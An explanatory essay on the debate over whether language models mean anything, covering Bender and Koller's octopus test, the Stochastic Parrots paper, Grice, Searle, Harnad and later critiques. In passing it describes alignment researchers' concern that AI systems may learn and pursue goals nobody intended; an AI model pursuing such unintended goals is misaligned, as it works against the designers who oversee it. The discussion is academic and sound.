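# The denial of communicative intent in language models: the octopus test, stochastic parrots and what followed

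## What do form, meaning and communicative intent mean here?

A language model is a computer system trained to predict strings of text. In 2020 and 2021, a group of linguists and AI ethics researchers denied that such a system means anything by the text it produces. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, and illustrated the point with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) claimed in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which gave language models their best-known nickname, that a language model's text is produced without communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind. Around the same time, a separate community of alignment researchers was asking whether AI systems might come to pursue goals that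 nobody had meant to give them.

People in this debate use "meaning", "intent" and "goal" in narrower senses than the ordinary ones. Readers can easily mistake a denial of one for a denial of another.

### Predicting the next word

Given the unfinished sentence "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the", a language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, with a high one for "tea", a lower one for "coffee" and a tiny one for "carburettor". In training, the network makes such predictions on a huge stock of existing text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly changes the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) so that the word the writer actually used would get a slightly higher probability next time. To produce new text, the system picks one of the likely words, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer string. Some models fill a gap in the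 middle of a sentence instead. Bender and colleagues count both kinds as language models because both are trained to predict strings, and they trace the idea back to Claude Shannon in 1949.

This procedure doesn't involve a kettle, and the network receives no record of who wrote the sentence, to whom or why, except where other text happens to mention it. Neither side disputes this. They disagree about what a network has to learn to predict well.

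Older language models, called n-gram models, predicted each word from the words just before it, usually five or fewer. Newer ones use a network design called the transformer, which takes in far longer stretches of text. Three transformer models matter for the papers of 2020 and 2021, and all three are long out of date.

Google's BERT, from 2019, is a gap-filling model. It had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text. Researchers then trained it a little further for each task, and it set records on several tests designed to measure language understanding or common sense. The field adopted it quickly. Bender and colleagues found that about 26% of a sample of papers from three leading conferences since 2018 cited it. But closer testing undermined some of its high scores. Bender and Koller report a 2019 study by Niven and Kao, who took a test of argument comprehension on which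 BERT had done surprisingly well and added altered copies of the questions, so that the answer could no longer be guessed from particular words. On the revised test, BERT scored no better than chance.

GPT-2, also from 2019, continues text rather than filling gaps. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes a network of 1.5 billion parameters, trained on eight million web pages, that could write a page or more of coherent prose. On familiar topics such as Brexit, about half of its samples were reasonable. It scored 70.7% on a test of identifying which noun a pronoun refers to, where people score above 92%. It sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water. OpenAI listed the fires as a failure of "world modeling", a label which suggests that the network did some modelling of the world. OpenAI initially withheld the full model for fear of misuse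 and released a smaller one.

GPT-3 followed in 2020 with 175 billion parameters. GPT-2 could already attempt new tasks without further training, though mostly with weak results. GPT-3 did this much better, and on some tests it rivalled systems trained specially for them. A user typed examples of the task, typically between ten and a hundred, and the model continued the pattern. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word in a sentence after a single definition, and that human evaluators had trouble telling its news articles from human ones. It still did poorly on some reading comprehension tests and on one set of questions about whether one statement follows from another. Bender and Koller had BERT and GPT-2 in mind when they wrote, while the 2021 paper also addressed GPT-3.

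### One sentence, several layers

Suppose Ana is sitting in a draught and says "It's cold in here" to Ben, who is next to the open window. She wants him to close it.

The *form* of what Ana said is what a microphone could pick up. Bender and Koller define form as any observable realization of language: marks on a page, the bytes of a text file, the movements of a speaker's mouth or a signer's hands. The *conventional meaning*, which they also call standing meaning, is what the sentence contributes wherever anyone uses it, in this case roughly that the temperature is low where the speaker is. The *communicative intent* is what Ana wants to bring about in Ben by saying it. A technician who steps into a cold store and says the same four words may only want to report that the cooling works. The form and conventional meaning are the same in both cases, but the intent is different.

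In Bender and Koller's notation, E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents and S is the set of standing meanings. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which the expression e can be used to evoke the intent i. "It's cold in here" appears in many such pairs, one with Ana's intent and another with the technician's. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning, and differs between languages such as English and Thai. Bender and Koller define *understanding* as recovering i from e.

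C helps a listener recover the speaker's intent, but it isn't enough on its own. Ana has an intent i and chooses an expression e whose standing meaning s suits it in the circumstances. Ben reconstructs s from e, then uses what he knows about Ana and the situation to work out i. He may have to infer a great deal in that second step. Bender and Koller borrow an example from the psychologist Herbert Clark, "Never ask two China trips to the same party", where the hearer has to see that "China trip" has a sense no dictionary gives, a person who has lately been to China and may go on about it.

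Communicative intents concern something outside language, though not necessarily something physical. Bender and Koller allow for bank accounts, computer file systems and purely imaginary worlds. An intent is also different from a truth about the world, because speakers make mistakes and tell lies.

The 2020 thesis is that training on form alone does not give a system enough to learn either M or C. A reader could accept the claim about M and reject the one about C, on the ground that the standing meaning of "cold" might leave more traces in text than Ana's wish about a window does. The two papers also use the same vocabulary for different sides of communication. M describes what a listener must do, which is to recover somebody else's intent, while the 2021 denial concerns whether the system, as a speaker, has any intent of its own to convey. A system might conceivably recover other people's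 intent without having any of its own.

### Grice on what a speaker means

The idea that meaning starts from a speaker's intentions comes from the British philosopher Paul Grice. Bender and Koller cite a 1968 paper of his, but he first set out the account in *Meaning* (Grice, 1957), where he separated two uses of the verb "mean". He called the use in "Those spots mean measles" natural meaning. The spots are evidence of measles, and if the patient turns out not to have measles, they did not mean measles. The verb is used differently when three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. Even if the conductor rang by mistake, the rings still meant that, because somebody meant something by them. A page of text from a language model could be evidence of many things, like the spots, without anyone having meant anything by it.

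For the second kind of meaning, a speaker has to satisfy three conditions.

1. The speaker intends to produce some effect in a hearer, such as a belief or an action.
2. The speaker intends the hearer to recognise this intention.
3. The speaker intends the recognition to help bring the effect about.

Grice arrived at the later conditions by finding cases that the earlier ones let through. Somebody who leaves B's handkerchief at the scene of a murder, so that the detective will suspect B, satisfies the first condition, but he has not told the detective anything. So the speaker must also intend the hearer to notice his intention. Herod meets this condition too when he presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, since he wants her to believe that John is dead and wants her to see that he wants this. Grice still would not call this telling her, because seeing the head is enough to convince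 her. He makes the same point by comparing a photograph with a drawing. If I show a man a photograph of his wife with another man, it would make him suspicious even if he had found it by accident, whereas if I draw the scene for him, the drawing has an effect only if he thinks I am informing him of something and not just doodling.

Grice's conditions are slightly awkward to apply to the example of Ana's window. He held that only the speaker's primary intention counts towards what she means. If Ana wants Ben to believe that the room is cold, and expects that belief to send him to the window, then she meant only that it was cold, and his closing the window is a further effect she hoped for. If she wants Ben to see that she is asking him, and to act partly because he sees it, then the request is part of what she meant. People rarely settle which of the two it was in daily life, and Bender and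 Koller's looser notion, an intent that an expression can serve to evoke, does not require them to.

Grice required somebody who aims at an effect in a hearer and counts on the hearer to work out that aim. He allowed for unplanned remarks and expressly denied that he was filling conversation with hidden psychological events. Still, it is hard to see how anything could meet his requirement without some grasp, however rough, of what the hearer believes and notices. So, at least on Grice's account, the 2021 denial of communicative intent is not independent of the denial of a model of the reader, because communicative intent requires such a model.

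In another of his cases, a man wants a greedy visitor to leave his room, so he throws a pound note out of the window, and the visitor runs after it. The man has a goal and pursues it by predicting how the visitor will behave, but he does not mean anything by throwing the banknote, because his plan does not depend on the visitor recognising his intention. If a *goal* is any outcome that a system organises its behaviour to bring about, then having a goal requires less than having a communicative intent.

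### Two older arguments about symbols

The 2020 paper also drew on an argument by the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle discussed programs that answered questions about short stories, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger had eaten it. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story. Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and an English rulebook that tells him which characters to hand out in response to those that come in. With good enough rules, his answers would look like a native speaker's, but he still would not understand a word. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs the program, he concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The best-known objection is that the man is only a part,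 and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the entire system would be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the journal printed 27 comments along with the article, and the literature has grown ever since. The objection that the whole system understands seems to fit language models rather well, because a trained network contains no counterpart to the man, which leaves the whole system as the only candidate for understanding.

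Ten years later the psychologist Stevan Harnad recast the worry as a question about learning. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters and further definitions. He thought this would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, and impossible as a way of learning a first language. Codebreakers manage something similar, but Harnad attributed their success to their first language and experience of the world. His solution was to connect the elementary symbols to the senses. A learner acquires detectors for the features that distinguish horses from other things, attaches the word "horse" to what they detect, and builds further terms from such words. *Grounding* refers to this kind of connection between words and things outside language.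 Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems in his strict sense, and proposed them as the mechanism for learning the detectors. A text-only language model is a neural network, but like the dictionary learner it has only words to learn from, which is why Bender and Koller could apply his problem to it.

Unlike Searle's argument, Bender and Koller's can be tested against evidence. They predicted that a system trained only on form would sooner or later fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Searle granted that the room's answers were perfect and still denied that it understood, so no conversation with the room could prove him wrong.

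### The two groups of researchers

Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller works on language technology at Saarland University. Bender wrote the 2021 paper with Timnit Gebru, who is known for her work on AI ethics; Angelina McMillan-Major of the University of Washington; and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender (2021) lists Margaret Mitchell in place of Shmitchell in the slides of her talk *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*. Gebru left Google in December 2020 and Mitchell left early in 2021. Headlines collected on the University of Washington page *Stochastic Parrots* link Gebru's exit to the paper.

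Both papers addressed problems that already existed. Bender and Koller objected to papers in their own field that described BERT as a model that "understands" sentence relationships. They considered this a gross overclaim if the word had its everyday sense, and thought it needed a definition if it was a technical term. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) added concerns about the energy that training consumes, the prejudices that models absorb from text on the web, and the research effort devoted to passing tests of understanding without understanding. The denial of intent belongs with these concerns, because people read fluent text as though someone meant it and would answer for it, and both papers held that there is no such person behind a model's text.

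Alignment researchers ask instead how to get an AI system to pursue its designers' aims. They point out that training rewards behaviour, and that more than one goal can produce the same good behaviour during training. A system might therefore learn a goal that nobody intended, and the difference might show only later, when the system is more capable or its circumstances have changed. In 2020 much of this work was about systems that did not exist yet. The danger it describes does not depend on whether the system means anything by what it writes, because a system could pursue a goal without meaning anything, like the man with the banknote.

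## What does the octopus thought experiment argue?

Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". They meant that nobody has to test such a system to find this out, and that a larger one of the same kind will fare no better. The octopus illustrates the claim, but the reasoning doesn't depend on him. The paper does not number its premises. Laid out in order, they come to something like this:

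1. Meaning links language to something outside language: M links expressions to intents, and C links them to standing meanings. A standing meaning must itself have an interpretation, such as a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world.
2. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it.
3. A learner can acquire M or C only from data that carry enough information about the intents or the standing meanings, as well as about the expressions.
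4. A language model trains on expressions alone, and these do not carry enough of that information.
5. Therefore a language model learns neither M nor C, and it does not understand language.

They predict that such a system will eventually fail a sensitive test, partly because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, and a suitable answer to a new intent depends on connecting words with things.

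The argument depends mainly on the claim that expressions alone don't carry enough information to learn meaning from. Bender and Koller accept that what people wanted to communicate shapes the text they write, and that whatever the octopus learns reflects the intents of the people he listens to and the meaning relation they share. But they call it hopeless to infer those intents from the messages without some way of guessing what people meant and testing the guess. A child who thinks that "dog" covers anything with four legs will soon call a cat a dog in front of someone who corrects the mistake. A learner with only transcripts never gets that correction, however many transcripts it has, so Bender and Koller regard the quantity of text as irrelevant. Such a learner can still test a guess in one way, by seeing whether it helps to predict the next message. They assert that this is not enough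 and illustrate the point with thought experiments, but they offer no proof.

### The octopus on the cable

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands. Earlier visitors left telegraphs connected by an underwater cable, and A and B begin typing messages to each other. A deep-sea octopus, O, taps the cable. He is hyper-intelligent and very good at spotting statistical patterns, but he knows no English at first and cannot see the islands. In time he learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. He notices that certain words appear in similar contexts, and perhaps concludes that they are somewhat interchangeable. If someone put a coconut and a rope in front of him, he still couldn't tell which word referred to which object. Then he gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself, pretending to be B.

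Bender and Koller treat the question of whether A will notice the deception as a weak form of the Turing test. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that a machine can be said to think if a human judge cannot tell it from a person in a written conversation. O's task is easier than that machine's because A has no reason to be suspicious. How long O can fool her depends on what she wants to talk about.

At first A wants company, and she and B spend their evenings exchanging trivial notes. In the slides of the conference talk, which Bender reused in the University of Washington computational linguistics class *Neural language models*, a remark about a pretty sunset gets a reply about lava lamps. O could plausibly produce messages like these even though he has never seen a lamp, because their purpose is mainly social and they only have to be coherent. The concession to language models here is that a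 system with no grasp of meaning can keep up a friendly conversation. Such a conversation is therefore poor evidence that a system grasps meaning.

Next, A invents a coconut catapult. She sends B detailed building instructions and asks how the build went and what could be improved. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he couldn't build the catapult even if he had the materials. But he has noticed that "coconut" and "rope" occur in similar contexts to "mango" and "nail", and that B often said "Cool idea, great job!" when A talked about similar things, so he sends that reply. A may well accept it, but it doesn't answer her question about improvements. If she pressed him, he could only draw on earlier replies to similar messages.

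Finally, an angry bear chases A. She grabs a couple of sticks and begs B for a way to make them into a weapon. Stock praise won't help, because she needs an answer that fits these sticks and this bear. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A before she noticed the deception.

The bear scenario is a memorable ending but a rather messy test because, as Bender and Koller note, the task takes reasoning and creative thinking as well as a link between words and things. A person in B's position could understand every word of A's message and still have no idea what to do with two sticks, and nobody would conclude that they did not know English. So O's failure would not, on its own, show that he lacked meaning.

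O has also been exposed to far less language than the systems he stands for. He has eavesdropped on two people who, as far as we know from the story, had never mentioned bears before. A language model is trained on text from a huge number of writers, some of whom have met bears and many of whom have given advice about them. Bender and Koller would answer that O could listen for as long as he liked without learning what a bear is. That answer supports the claim about what he can learn, but it gives much less support to the prediction that he won't know what to say, because someone who has read enough survival advice could repeat some of it without knowing what any of it referred to.

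### The hearer's share of the work

A's reaction to "Cool idea, great job!" matters to the argument as much as O's ignorance does. She knows that people who send English sentences usually want to convey something, so she assumes that this sender does too. Because she thinks the sender is B, she supplies the intent herself, taking the words to mean that he has read the instructions and likes the catapult. According to the analysis on the University of Washington slides, O's messages did not make sense, but A, as an active listener, could make sense of them.

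People readily find meaning in text that nobody meant. Bender and Koller give the example of ELIZA, a conversation program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. People became attached to it although they knew it was artificial. A reader's impression of being understood is therefore weak evidence that a system understands. This matters for any test that relies on human judges, including Turing's.

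But hearers also have to interpret what human speakers say. Someone has to work out that a "China trip" is a person, and nobody infers from that effort that the speaker meant nothing. A would have interpreted "great job" in the same way if it had come from B. Her interpretation explains how O could deceive her, but it doesn't establish that he had nothing to contribute. That conclusion depends on the earlier premises about what he could have learned.

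O is also an odd stand-in for a system without intentions, because he gets lonely, forms a plan and deceives A on purpose. He wants her to believe that he is B, and he counts on her not recognising that intention. By Grice's conditions, he therefore does not mean by his messages that he is B, much as the man who threw the banknote meant nothing by throwing it. But he still has a goal, and he pursues it by predicting how a reader will respond. The octopus is therefore no guide to whether a language model has anything it wants to convey, because he has a mind in the story.

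### Java code and unpaired photographs

Bender and Koller recognised that the bear example tests several abilities at once, so they added two cases meant to isolate the learning of meaning. One uses the programming language Java. Designers of programming languages try to exclude ambiguity, so the gap between what an expression conventionally means and what someone means by it on a given occasion hardly matters. The meaning of a Java program e is simply the function i that maps each possible input to its output. For example, a program that reads a number and prints its double means the function that maps 4 to 8 and 10 to 20. The meaning relation for Java, J ⊆ E × I, contains all such pairs of programs and functions.

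In another thought experiment, a language model of any design is trained, for any length of time, on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub and nothing else. It gets no compiler, sample inputs or outputs. It is then given a program and has to produce the result of running it. According to the University of Washington slides, the program could even be one from the training data. The model could predict very well which symbols tend to follow an asterisk in Java, but it would have had no chance to learn that the asterisk multiplies.

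The other case returns to English. A model trains on a large body of text and a very large collection of photographs, with no captions or other indication of which texts concern which pictures. It may learn anything it can from the pictures alone. It then gets a photograph and has to answer how many of the dogs in it are jumping. Or, given that Kim saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", it has to mark the part that Kim found cute. This case is more instructive than the first because the model has visual experience. It might have learned to tell dogs from cats by sight and learned how writers use the word "dog", but it would still have no evidence that the word refers to dogs rather than cats.

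Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculous and unfair to the model. They argue that the tests are unfair because the training data left out the meaning being tested. The Java data didn't include what the machine is supposed to do when given the code, and the English data didn't include which things in the world the words refer to. Someone who has learned what Java means can execute it, and someone who has learned what English means can answer questions in English about a picture.

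The cases illustrate a missing connection well. They are less convincing as evidence that the connection is impossible to find, because a reader who thinks the tests are hopeless may be relying on an intuition about learning from patterns that nobody had checked on a large scale. The photograph case is also open to an objection that the octopus case is not. If words for dogs relate to other words somewhat as pictures of dogs relate to other pictures, a learner might match the words to the pictures without any captions. Bender and Koller do not discuss this possibility for pictures, but they concede something very similar for texts in different languages.

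### What children need

Bender and Koller argue that children do not learn a language just by hearing it, so their example does not show that a machine could. They cite several studies. Catherine Snow and colleagues noted in 1976 that Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Patricia Kuhl showed in 2007 that infants growing up with English could learn to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds from brief interactions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television or radio.

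Children seem to need joint attention, in which child and adult attend to the same thing and both know it. Dare Baldwin found in 1995 that toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from someone who was attending to the object with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. Michael Tomasello and Michael Farrar had reported in 1986 that toddlers had larger vocabularies when their caregivers named whatever the child was already looking at. Rechele Brooks and Andrew Meltzoff reported in 2005 that by 10 or 11 months, babies take account of whether an adult's eyes are open before following the adult's gaze. How much they follow it while vocalising predicts how many words they understand seven or eight months later.

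The University of Washington slides also explain why adults can still learn so much from books. Languages give rich cues to what people intend. Once people have learned a language through interaction, a step that language models skip, they can use it without sharing a situation with the writer.

These studies refute the easy reply, but they give much less support to the 2020 thesis itself. Kuhl's infants needed a live person even to learn to tell sounds apart, which is a matter of form. Language models learn a great deal about form without a live person, and Bender and Koller cite evidence that BERT had learned grammatical agreement and something like sentence structure. So a machine can evidently do without at least some of the help that a child needs. The television studies also fit poorly with Bender and Koller's view. The Dutch children saw things on screen while people talked about them,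 but still learned no German. If children were the standard, even pairing text with images would not be enough for a machine, yet Bender and Koller think that such pairing could teach it some meaning.

### What Bender and Koller conceded

Bender and Koller limit their thesis to systems trained only to predict strings. They allow that a system could learn meaning from additional data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They mention text with photographs attached, and records of conversations that include signs of whether an utterance succeeded, such as a listener's eye movements or stress level.

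The additional data can also be text. Reading-comprehension exercises and similar datasets contain information about how pieces of text relate to each other. In one common type, people have labeled whether a second sentence follows from the first. The labels are also strings, but people have specified what they stand for, and a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from them. The abbreviation "tl;dr" ("too long; didn't read") is a borderline case. Writers on the web put it before a short summary, and researchers had found that adding it to the end of a passage prompted GPT-2 to attempt a summary. Bender and Koller leave open whether the model had found instances of a relation without understanding the text, or whether the cue itself supplies a signal beyond pure form.

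Bender and Koller make a larger concession about Java. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check a program by stating what output a function should give for a certain input. If a file states that doubling 4 must yield 8, the training text contains part of the meaning relation J. Bender and Koller agree that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from this. But they insist that its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret unit tests, and that it would then have partial grounding in addition to form.

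It is not obvious why the developers would have to do this. A system that predicts text has to predict the 8 in that line like any other character, and it will do better if it has learned what doubling does, whether or not anybody told it which lines were tests. Ordinary prose contains similar passages, such as a recipe that says how the dough should look after an hour or a textbook that prints worked sums with their results. If such passages count as grounding, then a large collection of text is never purely form, and the thesis applies to hardly any real language model. If they don't count, it can't be for lack of information about what the expressions do.

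Judging by their wording, Bender and Koller were most troubled by a concession about translation. In 2018, Guillaume Lample and colleagues had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, without any sentences paired with their translations. Bender and Koller write that if such systems became as accurate as those trained on translated examples, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggest that accurate translation may not require a system to understand either sentence. They call this a surprising consequence of their argument, and do not treat it as a reason to abandon the argument.

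Bender and Koller also grant that BERT has probably learned something about meaning, in the sense of a useful but incomplete reflection of it. For example, a network's internal representations record that certain words have similar meanings. But they argue that these representations are not standing meanings, because they have no interpretation in terms of the world, and are not communicative intents, because they would not enable anyone to build a coconut catapult.

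### GPT-2 and the bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller tried GPT-2 in the octopus's role by typing A's plea about the bear and the sticks into a public demonstration of the model. GPT-2 replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" In the version on the University of Washington slides, A first calls out that a bear is chasing her, and GPT-2 replies that the bear is chasing *it*.

A model that continues text may do better if the prompt looks like the beginning of a text that contains an answer. So Bender and Koller wrote a story fragment in which a man named Robinson cries for help and a survivalist starts to explain what he can do. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, about half the size of the full model, and printed the first five continuations it generated.

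One reply was that Robinson should punch the bear with a stick, run to the store, wait for the bear to leave and then give her all the sticks. Another was that he should go back to civilisation for his gun. A third was that he should hold the sticks over his head, and that his heart would then stop and he would feel no fear. The fourth contained the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and turned into a news item about the police finding a bear near a shoreline. The last was that he should strap the sticks to his chest and run. Bender and Koller had also tried other characters. When they replaced the survivalist with the film hero Crocodile Dundee, his advice was to "just hug it and die". They found Robinson and the survivalist the most successful.

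They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which actions people tend to mention in connection with bears and sticks, and that nothing it produced would have helped A. This is a fair description, but they also attributed the failure to GPT-2 not knowing what the prompt or its own continuations meant, which the samples cannot show. A model might fail in this way because it had learned no meaning, or because it was too small to keep track of a scene for more than a sentence. A change of character also made a big difference, which suggests caution about drawing conclusions from any one prompt.

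In a second appendix, Bender and Koller tested GPT-2 on arithmetic. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" and again printed five continuations. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and the other contained no number and began a story about somebody called Blake. They commented that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", which is an easily checked prediction about every system of this kind.

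### Later models

The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which came out the same year, could do three-digit sums. It was a pure language model in the required sense, because its developers had trained it only to predict text.

In *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, Guerzhoy (2024) made this failure the centre of a university lesson on the debate. He cites experiments from 2023 in which Nayoung Lee and colleagues taught small transformers to add whole numbers, so the ability does not require a very large model. In his view, Bender and Koller went wrong by overlooking inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some explanations of its data over others. A table of every sum a learner has seen fits those examples as well as the rule of addition does. But a learner that prefers simple explanations will settle on the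 rule, which also covers sums it has never seen.

This points to a weakness in the 2020 paper. Bender and Koller argued that to keep producing sensible replies without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But their octopus already does more than memorise, since he reuses a reply about mangos for a message about coconuts. There may be many abilities between storing every exchange and knowing what a coconut is, and GPT-3's arithmetic was one of them.

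Guerzhoy extends the point from sums to the world, using astronomy as a comparison. Early astronomers watched lights move across the sky without knowing why, and tried several wrong theories. Copernicus's first models predicted the movements less well than the best Earth-centred models, but the simpler approach eventually won. An octopus might likewise go through the possible theories of what is happening above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explains the messages. Guerzhoy concludes only that nobody has given a clear reason why this should be impossible.

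The comparison is limited because, as Guerzhoy points out, astronomers could choose what to observe and O cannot, although Kepler relied heavily on observations that Tycho Brahe had already made. A larger difference is that the astronomers were looking at the planets, while O has access only to what two people say about such things. In one of his questions for students, O feels the tides and notices that certain words come up when the tide is high, so O could attach those words to something. Guerzhoy rightly calls this "cheating", because it would give O a bit of grounding that a text-only model lacks. He then asks whether numbers such as π could provide grounding without cheating, since they would be the same for O as for the people on the islands.

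Guerzhoy did not repeat the bear prompt, but a writer for the technology site MakeUseOf tried something close to it in *Can ChatGPT Save Your Life in the Wilderness*, asking ChatGPT what to do when a pack of wolves is hunting you. The advice resembled what ChatGPT had offered about fighting a bear. It said to stay calm, not run, make yourself look big and keep eye contact. Three of GPT-2's five continuations had Robinson running. A could have used ChatGPT's advice, whatever an expert would think of the details.

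It is nonetheless a poor test of the 2020 prediction. General advice from any of many websites would answer the question, whereas A wanted a weapon made from the sticks in her hand. ChatGPT is also not a pure language model, because OpenAI trained it further on people's ratings of its answers. Those ratings look very much like the information about successful and unsuccessful utterances that Bender and Koller said could teach a system some meaning. A sensible reply might therefore be partly due to training that their thesis did not cover. The sums are better evidence, because GPT-3 had no such training.

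### What a good answer refutes

If a text-only model gave A a clear and workable plan for her sticks, Bender and Koller would have been wrong to predict that a system in O's position would fail at this point. This would also refute their claim about what the system can learn, but only on the further assumption that nobody can give such an answer without having learned what the words mean.

They need this assumption to predict the failure. O fails with the bear because, in their words, the task "requires the ability to map accurately between words and real-world entities". The good answer doesn't settle whether to give up the assumption or the thesis. Anyone who keeps the assumption must conclude that the model learned some meaning from text, and that the thesis is false. But one can also keep the thesis and say that survival advice doesn't require understanding after all. Bender and Koller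 made this argument about translation in advance. One could say the same of the sums, since a system can perhaps add by manipulating numerals correctly, with no idea that quantities exist.

The thesis predicts less each time its defenders make this move. If translation, arithmetic and advice about bears do not require understanding, it becomes hard to name a written task that does. The thesis is not refuted, but it no longer predicts what a text-only model will be unable to write. Its defenders would then be in the same position as Searle, who never expected the answers from his Chinese room to reveal the lack of understanding.

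Julian Michael made a similar distinction soon after the paper appeared. In *To Dissect an Octopus*, Michael (2020) agreed with critics that, if the octopus is read as a behavioural test like Turing's, the claim is dubious, narrow or of little practical importance. But he thought the argument was still valuable for science and for the design of real systems, as long as people didn't read it mainly as a prediction about test results.

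Part of that value is Bender and Koller's advice to their own field to examine a system's successes as carefully as its errors. They describe a 2019 study in which Tom McCoy and colleagues examined why BERT did well at deciding whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was relying heavily on how many words the two sentences shared. A system that does this will conclude from "the cat chased the dog" that the dog chased the cat. When McCoy and colleagues built a set of questions on which this shortcut gave wrong answers, BERT scored well below chance. They found the shortcut by asking how BERT got its answers right, and researchers have to ask the same about a model that gives good advice about bears.

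## What did the stochastic-parrots paper add?

Bender and Koller had denied that a text-only model could understand what other people write. In 2021 Bender and colleagues also claimed that the text such a model produces has no intent or knowledge behind it. The claim takes up one paragraph and a footnote in a fourteen-page paper that is mostly about energy use, training data and prejudice. That paragraph ends with the phrase "a stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means involving chance, as when a model picks one of the likely next words.

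### From test scores to three denials

The claim builds on an earlier section of the paper about wasted research effort. Many researchers were measuring how well BERT and similar models did on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues thought this work revealed little, because "no actual language understanding is taking place". As evidence, they cited the drop in scores when researchers removed accidental cues from the questions. They also summarized the 2020 argument that a language pairs form with meaning, so models trained only on form have no access to meaning. They left out Bender and Koller's concessions about unit tests, "tl;dr" and what BERT had probably learned, so the thesis looks firmer in 2021 than it did in 2020.

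They also revived an argument by the late Karen Spärck Jones, who had mainly n-gram models in mind. She held that anyone who applies a language model to a task takes on one of three commitments, usually without saying so. One is to treat the input as a garbled version of the output, which suits speech recognition, where the sound is a noisy version of the words, but rarely suits anything else. Another is to give up on explaining the task and use the model as a convenient tool. The last is to assume that, given the output, the input carries no further information about the meaning:

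I(input; meaning | output) = 0

For summarising, this would mean that someone who had read the summary could learn nothing more about the meaning from the full article, which is plainly false. Spärck Jones's argument is aimed at researchers who want to explain language. A company that only wants a useful product can choose the convenient tool, and the argument doesn't imply that the tool will work badly.

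The paper's next section discusses the people who read the models' output. Its main example is a text about the Wagner group, a Russian mercenary company, that Kris McGuffie and Alex Newhouse got from GPT-3. GPT-3 produced a biography of the group's leader, Dmitry Utkin, in which he has sat in the Russian parliament since 2016, has led units against Ukraine since 2014, and lives in Moscow but often travels to Syria. The text reads smoothly enough that most readers would not immediately wonder how one man could do all this. Bender and colleagues call such text "seemingly coherent" because they think readers supply the coherence.

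Their explanation starts from how people communicate. Two people in conversation share some common ground and know that they share it. Each has things to convey, and each keeps track of what the other is thinking. People use the same abilities when the other person is absent, so the reader of an unsigned note forms a rough idea of whoever wrote it. Readers of GPT-3's biography do this too, although nobody wrote it. Bender and colleagues then deny that a language model's text is grounded in any of the following:

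1. communicative intent;
2. "any model of the world";
3. "any model of the reader's state of mind".

The denials of communicative intent and of a world model do not simply follow from the claim that a model cannot learn meaning. Someone can know what a sentence means and have nothing to tell anybody, so even a system that had learned all of English might lack communicative intent. The denial of a world model goes beyond the 2020 thesis in another way. A network trained on thousands of written directions around one town might come to contain something that works like a street plan. It could then give correct directions for routes it had never seen, without being able to pick out a single street in a photograph. Bender and Koller would say that the network doesn't know what "the bakery" refers to, but even if they were right, it would still have a model of the town.

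The phrase "grounded in" also matters. In *🎯🦜*, the artist Eryk Salvaggio (2026) reads the passage line by line and points out that the denials concern what the text rests on, not what the system contains. A network could contain a street plan without using it when it writes. So refuting the denial of a world model requires finding such a model in the network and showing that the output depends on it.

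### Does the training data settle the matter?

Bender and colleagues argue that a language model's text cannot be grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because "the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener" and because the machine cannot share thoughts.

Taken literally, the remark about the data looks false, because the web is full of forum replies, letters and product reviews in which people share thoughts with somebody. Salvaggio calls this the easy rebuttal, and answers that the data preserve the surface of these exchanges but not the intent behind them. A more charitable reading is that the *system* never shared a thought with anybody during training. It predicted the next word in other people's conversations, and nobody replied to it. On this reading, the remark is true of any system trained only to predict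 strings.

The best argument that a language model lacks communicative intent is that all its abilities come from training, and each adjustment in training depended only on how well it had predicted a word, never on whether a reader believed something, did something or noticed an intention. By Grice's conditions, meaning something involves aiming at an effect of this kind, and nothing in the training favoured a model with such an aim over one without it. Exposure to other people's communication doesn't make up for this, just as, in Salvaggio's comparison, a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic.

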